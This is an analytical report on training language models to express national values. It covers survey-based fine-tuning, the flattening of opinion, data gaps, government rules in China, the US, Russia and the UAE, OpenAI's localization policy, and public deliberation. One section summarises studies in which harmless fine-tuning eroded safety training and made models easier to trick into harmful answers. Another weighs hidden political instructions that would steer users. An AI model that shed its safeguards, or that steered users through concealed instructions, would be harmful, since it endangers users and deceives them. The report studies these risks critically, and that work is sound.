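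|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Prompted with similar survey statements | 75.1 | 269 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

CultureRL did best on all three tests. Its good score on the first is unsurprising, because the norms came from the same survey, but the other two tests are more independent. Fine-tuning, a simpler procedure, achieved most of the same improvement on the first two. The quality of the rewards also depends on the model that assigns them, GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments matched human labels 81% of the time on 101 of the answers.

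### From survey answers to advice

Zhao and colleagues also compared open-ended answers. One question, from a user in the PRISM dataset, was whether someone who has cut off their family completely should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. On the related survey questions, the fine-tuned and CultureRL versions of the Iraqi model both chose the most common Iraqi answer. But in their written replies, the fine-tuned model listed considerations on both sides, while the CultureRL model said yes and cited the importance of family in Iraq.

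Zhao and colleagues regard the first reply as a failure, because the model stopped expressing Iraqi values once it had to write freely. If the aim is to express the majority's view, they are right, and the example fits the earlier finding that a model's questionnaire answers predict its advice poorly. It is less clear that the second reply serves the user better. People who cut off their family often have a serious reason, such as violence, and an Iraqi with such a reason may need help weighing a duty that the people around them already insist on.

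The method would produce stereotyped answers even if it worked perfectly. It treats each country's most common answer as the norm, gives no reward for staying neutral and penalizes any contradiction. The evaluation has the same bias. GPT-4o chose the better of two replies after reading the list of the country's norms, and it preferred CultureRL's replies for most of the nine countries. No Iraqis were asked to compare the replies, so it is unknown whether they would agree with GPT-4o.

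Writing well does not guarantee good judgement either. Of the fine-tuned models, Aya Expanse wrote the best English explanations after the Sri Lankan training, but it had become much worse at choosing between two statements. A developer therefore has to test a model on the task users will give it.

### Flattening

Flattening means that a model gives one typical answer for a population that disagrees. Ordinary accuracy scores encourage this. Suppose 54% of people choose one answer, 27% a second, 15% a third and 4% a fourth. A model that reproduces this spread will match a randomly chosen person only 39% of the time (0.54² + 0.27² + 0.15² + 0.04²), while one that always gives the first answer will match 54% of the time, so training that rewards matches pushes a model towards the majority answer.

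Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as particular people from those countries. After training, the models' answers matched the real people's more closely in every case, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. But their answers also varied much less between countries. On a measure of this variation, real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

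The models' typical answer was not always the majority's. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the real respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models gave "not very much" every time. Results for one Nigerian persona were poor in every family of models, and one Qwen model's match with that persona fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found the same pattern with larger models, and also measured how much answers varied within countries. The most accurate model, fine-tuned on survey answers, predicted 57.9% of individual answers correctly in 12 countries. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have got 52.6% right. A table of the most common answers in each country would have got 63.2% right, although it has the advantage of being made from the answers it predicts. The standard deviation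 of the model's answers was half that of real people's. It was 70–87% of the human figure in the sample's rich Western countries, and 11% in Nigeria.

Much of this loss happens before anyone tries to teach a model a culture. Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The spread of the raw model's answers was 1.22 times that of people's. The first of these stages, training on examples of following instructions, cut this to 0.59 times and hardly improved accuracy.

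Simple fixes have not worked well. Making the best model choose its words more randomly changed fewer than 4% of its answers. When Ziaei trained a smaller model with a reward designed around the whole distribution of answers, the spread of its answers fell to 0.21. Mixing the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model without that fine-tuning raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62, but for Nigeria it reached only 0.36.

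A model that flattens the differences of opinion within a country can't replace an opinion poll. Flattening is also a problem for advice, because an adviser needs to expect people in the same country to disagree. A flattened assistant would treat a Nigerian eldest child's doubts about the duty to stay at home as a mistake in the data.

### Old surveys and missing people

Most of these studies used the survey's seventh wave, whose Chinese interviews date from 2018. A model fine-tuned on those interviews today would express views that are eight years old. Answers about religion may have changed little since then, but answers about war, migration or science could easily have shifted during and after the pandemic.

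Models can fill some gaps in survey data. Ziaei cites work by Kim and Lee, who fine-tuned a model on a long-running American survey and estimated individuals' opinions in years when the survey had not asked a particular question. The estimates were fairly good, but weaker for questions the survey had never asked. Most countries have nothing comparable to the half-century of such data in the United States.

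Many countries have no data. According to *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), the World Values Survey and its European counterpart together cover 92 countries. That is about half the number of UN member states. Even rich countries can be missing from a survey wave. Czolgowski and Iyasele wanted to compare the Polish model with Polish respondents, but Poland was not in the seventh wave, so they used Slovaks. The two countries are neighbours that share a Catholic and communist past, but a Polish user might not accept a Slovak average as "Polish values".

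Within countries, small groups are the first to be left out of the data. Czolgowski and Iyasele had to drop nine of their 72 planned personas because the survey had interviewed fewer than ten people matching each one. Of the 205 people in the Sri Lankan survey, 162 were Sinhalese and three were Burghers, a small minority of partly European descent. The survey was available in Tamil, but the training data and the test were not, so the project can't show how its models treat Tamil speakers.

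A country that collects its own data can also get strange results. In Sri Lanka, whose civil war ended in 2009, the eleven values that missed the 50% mark included peace (32%), democracy (11%) and opposition to corruption (8%). The researchers suspect that their questions about democracy and corruption did not measure support properly. This is surely right, since few people anywhere favour corruption. But the values still dropped off the list, and the models trained on it learned a version of Sri Lankan values without peace or democracy.

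### Side effects on facts and safety

Training on values can change how a model answers factual questions. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a broad exam in subjects such as mathematics and biology, where culture should hardly matter. The chat version of Llama scored 45.4 out of 100 before training and between 40.1 and 46.1 with the ten cultural adapters. The raw version's score changed far more, from 35.1 before training to between 19.7 and 48.7 after.

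Learning Turkish views on religion shouldn't make a model worse at biology, so much of the swing probably comes from how well each adapter followed the exam's instructions. When the training data combined survey answers with described situations, the chat version scored 50.4, higher than before any training. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite an experiment in which training a model on principles collected from the public left its MMLU score within 0.1% of the original. Changes in factual answers are therefore a risk, but good training data can apparently prevent them.

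The evidence on safety is less direct. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can accidentally undo that training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral became easier to trick into giving harmful answers after training on harmless data about mathematics, film reviews or code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) still describes safety training as fragile under fine-tuning.

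None of these three results involved cultural data. The training by Banerjee and colleagues made models less harmful, at least towards the cultures they tested, so training on cultural data could make a model either more or less harmful. But survey answers are the kind of harmless-looking data that causes trouble, and their content could also do harm. If most people in a country say that a wife should obey her husband, a model trained on their answers might give worse advice to a woman whose husband hits her.

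### What to check before claiming a country's values

Czolgowski and Iyasele propose that developers find the groups a model matches worst, correct for them and then look for harm to every other group. The failures above call for a longer list. A developer who wants to say that an assistant has Jordanian values should do the following:

1. State what the model can do. Predicting what Jordanians would say, playing a Jordanian and advising one are different abilities. Survey tests alone support a claim only about survey answers.
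2. Compare it with cheap alternatives. These are the original model with Jordan named in the prompt, a table of the most common Jordanian answers, and the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary Arabic text. If the last of these does as well, the model has improved its Arabic.
3. Use new questions. The test should leave out everything in the training data, vary the wording and, once a newer wave of the survey is available, use its answers.
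4. Swap the countries. The Jordanian version should suit Jordanians better than a Moroccan version does. If one model serves both countries, improving it for one must not make it worse for the other.
5. Measure variety. The developer should compare the spread of the model's answers with that of real people's, for the whole country and for women, the old, the poor and religious minorities. It should name the groups for which it has too little data.
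6. Ask Jordanians about real advice. The judges should include people who reject the majority's norms, and they should say whether the advice was useful and whether it assumed things about the user that the user had not said. An AI judge can help to sort the answers but should not replace these people.
7. Repeat the tests of knowledge and safety after training, in Arabic as well as English. They should include cases in which a popular norm conflicts with the user's safety.

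## Who decides what a country's values are

A developer who runs all these checks still has to decide what "Jordanian values" means. It could mean what the government approves, what most Jordanians tell pollsters, or what they would say after discussing the question with people who disagree. If nobody else decides, the company that runs the model will decide, perhaps without noticing.

### When the government decides

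A government already makes the country's laws, so it has an obvious claim to decide how AI behaves there, and an elected government answers to voters for its decisions. The claim is weaker in the United Arab Emirates, an early example of a state seeking its own version of a leading chatbot, because its rulers are not elected.

Semafor reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government's own use. This version would speak the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One anonymous source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project "a political line consistent with the monarchy's". One person's account of a hope is much weaker evidence than a contract or a finished product would be.

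If the account is right, these are the rulers' values and not necessarily the country's. G42's chair is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. According to Computer Weekly, Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, ranked the UAE among the worst countries for political rights and civil liberties. Emiratis who disagree with the official line therefore have no safe way to say so. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, many from South Asia, and "Emirati values" may not describe them at all. The UAE was nonetheless the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI called "rooted in democratic values" in *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

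The partnership has grown since February. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, signed four agreements there on 2 November. Under one, AI helps officials check permit and certificate applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Another runs for five years and will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior official says the partnership began early in the year. Reports of these deals don't say whether OpenAI finished the chatbot that Semafor described, or what it would tell someone who asked about the monarchy.

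The permit project is a reasonable use of a government's authority. The state wrote the import rules, officials can trace each assessment to a particular rule, and they make the final decision themselves. An importer who is refused a permit can, at least in principle, read the rule and argue that it doesn't apply. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the rulers handled a protest well can't read and contest the basis for the answer if a hidden instruction shaped it.

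Schools are a harder case. A government may set the syllabus, and pupils have long learned an official version of history from textbooks. But parents and journalists can read a textbook, while each pupil's conversation with an AI tutor is different and private. OpenAI says in *The next phase of Education for Countries* that its education programme includes both Estonia and the UAE, so the programme's rules have to work with both an elected government and a hereditary monarchy.

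### Laws on what models may express

China goes furthest in prescribing models' values by law. Its 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. The list includes prosperity, harmony and patriotism, but also democracy, freedom and equality. Hardly anyone in Jordan or Germany would object to these words. The party's power lies in deciding what the words mean. The same rules also ban content that undermines national unity or harms the country's image.

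A Chinese technical standard from 2024 turns this into a test. The company must put together several sets of questions and meet a target on each:

- At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture.

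The last target matters most for values. A company could easily meet the other two with a model that changed the subject whenever politics came up, but the standard also requires models to give acceptable answers about China's political system.

In the United States, President Trump signed an order in July 2025 called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy, and only those, to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts.

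The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules. A company can turn down federal contracts and sell any model it likes to everyone else, and it can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model. But the order involves a political judgement about what neutrality is. It singles out one set of ideas as dogma, and the president who signed it had campaigned against those ideas. A later president could keep the word "neutral" and name a different dogma. Companies also save money by maintaining a single model, so conditions meant for federal agencies might affect what the public gets.

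Russia combines an official list of values with general censorship. A 2022 presidential decree lists "traditional" values for the state to protect, including patriotism, strong families, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. In November 2023 President Putin told an AI conference that Western models could be biased against Russian culture and that it would be dangerous to let them dominate in Russia. Neither the decree nor the speech set a test like China's for chatbots. But a December 2022 law bans "propaganda" for non-traditional sexual relations aimed at audiences of any age, including online, and a company that offers a chatbot in Russia has to take that law into account.

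All three governments describe what they want in terms that sound like shared values. None asked the public to choose these values or needed survey evidence that people held them.

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

Companies can refuse governments' requests or set conditions. OpenAI published its conditions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as Semafor's story. It will not allow any customer, including governments, to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

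OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also point out anything that has been added.

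These promises depend on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) encourages organizations and outside developers to follow the extra principles but does not require them to. A chatbot for the UAE government's own use could therefore fall outside the promise about the balance of facts. In one example, the Spec lets a developer tell the model to oppose affirmative action, and it notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A pro-monarchy chatbot might still break the rule against manipulation, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

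The October 2025 version also has an exception: localization must not override the more important rules in the Spec "except as it relates to legal compliance". The 2026 policy omits that phrase from the promise but still allows omissions that the law requires. Such omissions can easily change the balance of facts. If a user asks for the case for and against a law, and the censor removes the case against, the answer as a whole misleads even if every remaining sentence is accurate.

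Another gap is that OpenAI's rules don't settle whether a local version of the model may simply avoid politics. Under the Spec, no topic is off limits just because it is controversial. For example, the model should answer a question about Tiananmen Square by describing the 1989 protests and massacre instead of the square's architecture. But this rule is a "guideline", the Spec's lowest level of authority, and the promise about localization protects only the rules above that level. Under a separate rule against steering users, though, refusing to discuss controversial topics counts as a kind of steering.

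#### A question about gay rights

Suppose a student in a country where promoting homosexuality is illegal asks ChatGPT several questions. The table applies OpenAI's published rules to each question.

| The student's question | What OpenAI's rules call for | What the law might remove |
|---|---|---|
| Can treatment make me straight? | The medical evidence, which is that such treatment does not work and can do harm | Reassurance that being gay is healthy |
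| What is the punishment for gay sex here? | An accurate answer | Probably nothing |
| Is it wrong to be gay? | Relevant laws, social norms and different cultural views, usually without a verdict | The views that accept homosexuality |
| Can you write a speech for gay marriage? | The speech, because the model should generally argue any side on request | The whole speech |
| My father will hurt me if he finds out. Where can I go? | Easy access to safety information | The name of a gay support group |

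OpenAI adopts neither the local majority's verdict nor a Western liberal one on whether it is wrong to be gay. That is a defensible default, but its neutrality has limits. The Spec makes an exception for "fundamental human rights violations", such as genocide and slavery, which the model should clearly call wrong. The student might next ask whether the state should imprison gay people. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that an Australian state's ban on gay sex violated the right to privacy, but OpenAI still has to make a moral judgement about whether that makes imprisonment a fundamental violation or just another contested question.

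The company also has to decide how much the law forbids. Uganda's 2023 law, for example, provides for up to 20 years in prison for promoting homosexuality. A lawyer could argue that a sympathetic medical answer isn't promotion, but a company with staff in the country might withhold the answer rather than risk prosecution. OpenAI's policy does not prevent it from removing more than a court would require.

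Disclosure helps with most of these questions. A student who learns that ChatGPT has left out a speech because of a law knows that the speech exists and can look for it elsewhere. Omitting the speech without saying so would be worse, as would presenting the government's view as everyone's. But a notice doesn't help someone who needs a safe place to sleep tonight. OpenAI's promise of easy access to safety information has no stated exception for local law, so the answer should include the support group if that is the safest place to go. A government that bans such groups may well disagree, and it isn't clear what OpenAI would then do.

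#### Why the company is an awkward judge

Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company says its models mostly follow instructions from developers and users because it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI still decides which rules developers and users cannot change. The Spec is public, so users can criticize it, but they cannot vote out the people who wrote it.

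OpenAI also has a financial interest in good relations with some of the governments it would have to refuse. Semafor reports that MGX, an Emirati investment firm, bought shares in the company in 2025. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a huge new round of funding, with help from investors in the region, when it signed the deals in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. This doesn't show that OpenAI has bent its rules for the UAE, but it is a good reason for somebody outside the company to check.

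Even if OpenAI's promise is sincere, its models may not always follow it. In OpenAI's tests on scenarios covering the whole Spec, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87% of cases, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4o. These overall figures do not measure how often a localized version would distort the facts or fail to mention an omission.

### Majorities and the people they outvote

Letting a survey majority decide would take the choice away from ministries and companies, and it has the appeal of counting everyone equally. But people who answer a survey describe their own views, and most have never been asked whether those views should shape the advice their neighbours get.

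Most people are also in the minority on something. If 70% of people hold the majority view on each of ten unrelated questions, only about 3% (0.7¹⁰) hold it on all ten. An assistant that always followed the majority would therefore disagree with nearly everyone on something. For most users this would be an occasional annoyance, but gay people, religious minorities or women who want to leave their husbands could face it on the questions that matter most to them.

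The philosopher Susan Moller Okin set out the best-known version of this worry in 1997, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* Okin was writing about special rights for minority cultures in liberal countries, such as exemptions from general laws. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much of a culture concerns home life, including marriage, sex, children and inheritance.
2. Rules about home life affect women more than men, and many of them give men control over women.
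3. The people who speak for a culture are usually its older men, who benefit from these rules.
4. Rights that protect the culture will therefore often protect men's power over women.

Okin concluded that some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed to treat them as equals. She also wanted women to take part in any negotiation about a group's rights, especially younger women, because older women often have a stake in the existing rules.

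Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights, accepted much of this in his reply, *Liberal Complacencies*. He distinguishes two kinds of claim a group can make. External protections shield the group from decisions by the larger society, for example by securing its land or language. Internal restrictions limit what the group's own members may do or say. Kymlicka argues that liberals can support the first kind but should reject the second, including restrictions on women within the family.

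The distinction works fairly well for AI, even though the group is now a whole country and the outsider is a foreign company. Jordan would be asking for an external protection if it insisted that an assistant speak good Arabic and not treat American family life as the norm. It would be imposing an internal restriction if it made the assistant hide information about getting a divorce from Jordanian women.

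Default advice is harder to classify. Okin had already objected that much of the pressure on women is informal and private, so a group could formally pass Kymlicka's test while teaching its daughters that their wishes count for less. A fitted assistant could add to that pressure without any law. An eldest daughter who asks in private about a job abroad may want a view she cannot get at home, and an assistant that starts from the majority's view will repeat what her family has already told her. Letting her change the default would help only if she knew the assistant had one.

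#### Freezing values that are changing

The majority opinion in a country can change a lot, as it did in Ireland on divorce. In 1986, 63.5% of voters chose to keep the constitutional ban on divorce. In 1995, 50.3% voted to lift it, and in 2019, 82% voted to make divorce easier. An assistant fitted to Irish values in 1986 would have been out of date on divorce by 1995.

It might also have slowed the change. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and some of them used an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those who did were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

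A simple calculation shows how such influence could lock in a majority. Between the first two Irish votes, support for allowing divorce grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Suppose that growth had continued, but assistants repeating the majority's view had also led 4% of supporters to change their minds each year. At 38% support, that loss would have been about 1.5 points a year, cancelling the growth. Support would have stalled there, and the assistants would still have matched Irish values in each new survey.

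The 4% figure is invented, and the effect could be much smaller. People also hear from relatives, priests and newspapers, and some react against advice they dislike. But the example shows why updating the survey data is not enough. If assistants influence the people surveyed, the next survey partly measures that influence. An assistant that presented both sides would do less to preserve the majority view, even if it was fitted to the same country.

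### Asking the public to deliberate

Public deliberation lets people hear other views before they decide, so the result should depend less on ignorance or on how a question is worded. The AI companies' exercises so far have mostly been simpler. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

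The organizers used software that groups participants by how they vote. It found two groups, and the organizers kept the statements that both tended to support. They turned these into a list of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on the public's list and another on its own. The first model was about as capable as the second and showed less social bias, so public input can shape a working model.

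The exercise is a less convincing model for deciding a country's values:

- Participants voted on statements but did not discuss them with each other. The average person voted on fewer than 40, so most people never saw most of the proposals.
- Everyone was American, so the result has no authority in Jordan or India.
- Keeping only what both groups supported leaves out the hardest questions. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual preferences, while others wanted the reverse. The eldest child's dilemma depends on exactly this disagreement.
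- Requiring support from both groups protects a minority only if it is large enough for the software to detect. A group that makes up 2% of the population would probably disappear into a larger one.
- Anthropic kept the final say. It later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models, but it had no obligation to adopt anything.

In 2025, OpenAI similarly asked roughly 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and it too decided which suggestions to accept.

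Deliberation had more authority behind it in Ireland. A constitutional convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair met between 2012 and 2014. Its members heard experts and campaigners, discussed the issues in small groups, and voted 79% in favour of allowing same-sex marriage. The government then left the final decision to the public in a 2015 referendum, in which 62% of voters agreed. The gap between the two figures shows that people who have deliberated, or who agreed to take part, may not think like everyone else.

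A country could use a similar process to settle a few general rules for AI in its schools or hospitals, such as whether a chatbot should suggest involving the family in medical decisions, but it could not hold a convention on every question users ask. The process also depends on freedoms that some countries lack. A gay Emirati would take a serious risk by speaking honestly in a public meeting, and a convention without such people would again leave the decision to the majority.

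### How the four compare

The comparison depends on what is being decided, so the table describes each authority at its best and at its worst.

| Authority | Legitimacy | Protection of dissenters | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Good for published laws under an elected government, poor for a hidden political line | Depends on courts and a free press | High, because it can fine companies or block their products |
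| Survey majority | Counts people equally, but they never agreed to govern each other this way | None, unless someone adds it | High where recent surveys exist |
| Deliberating public | Good if participants represent the country and their decision has consequences | Better than a survey, though small groups can still lose | Low for many separate questions, reasonable for a few general rules |
| Company | Poor, since users did not choose it to settle moral questions | Can be good if it has firm rules and keeps them under pressure | High, because it controls the model |

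Governments and companies have the most power over the model, and they can use that power without anyone's agreement. The other two authorities, which depend on the public's views, have no power of their own. In practice, "a country's values" will therefore probably mean whatever a government and a company agree on, especially where the public cannot object to either.

But each authority can limit the others. Surveys can show that a minister is wrong to claim the whole nation agrees, which is the kind of cultural excuse Wong warned about. A company that sells in many countries can refuse to remove safety information in any of them, which helps maintain a minimum standard of human rights. An elected parliament can require companies to publish their rules and let outsiders test whether the models follow them.

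For any of this to work, people need to know who has changed an assistant's answers. OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions made for legal reasons partly meets this need for ordinary ChatGPT users. It would be more useful if it also covered the versions that governments commission for themselves, because those are the versions whose instructions governments control most.
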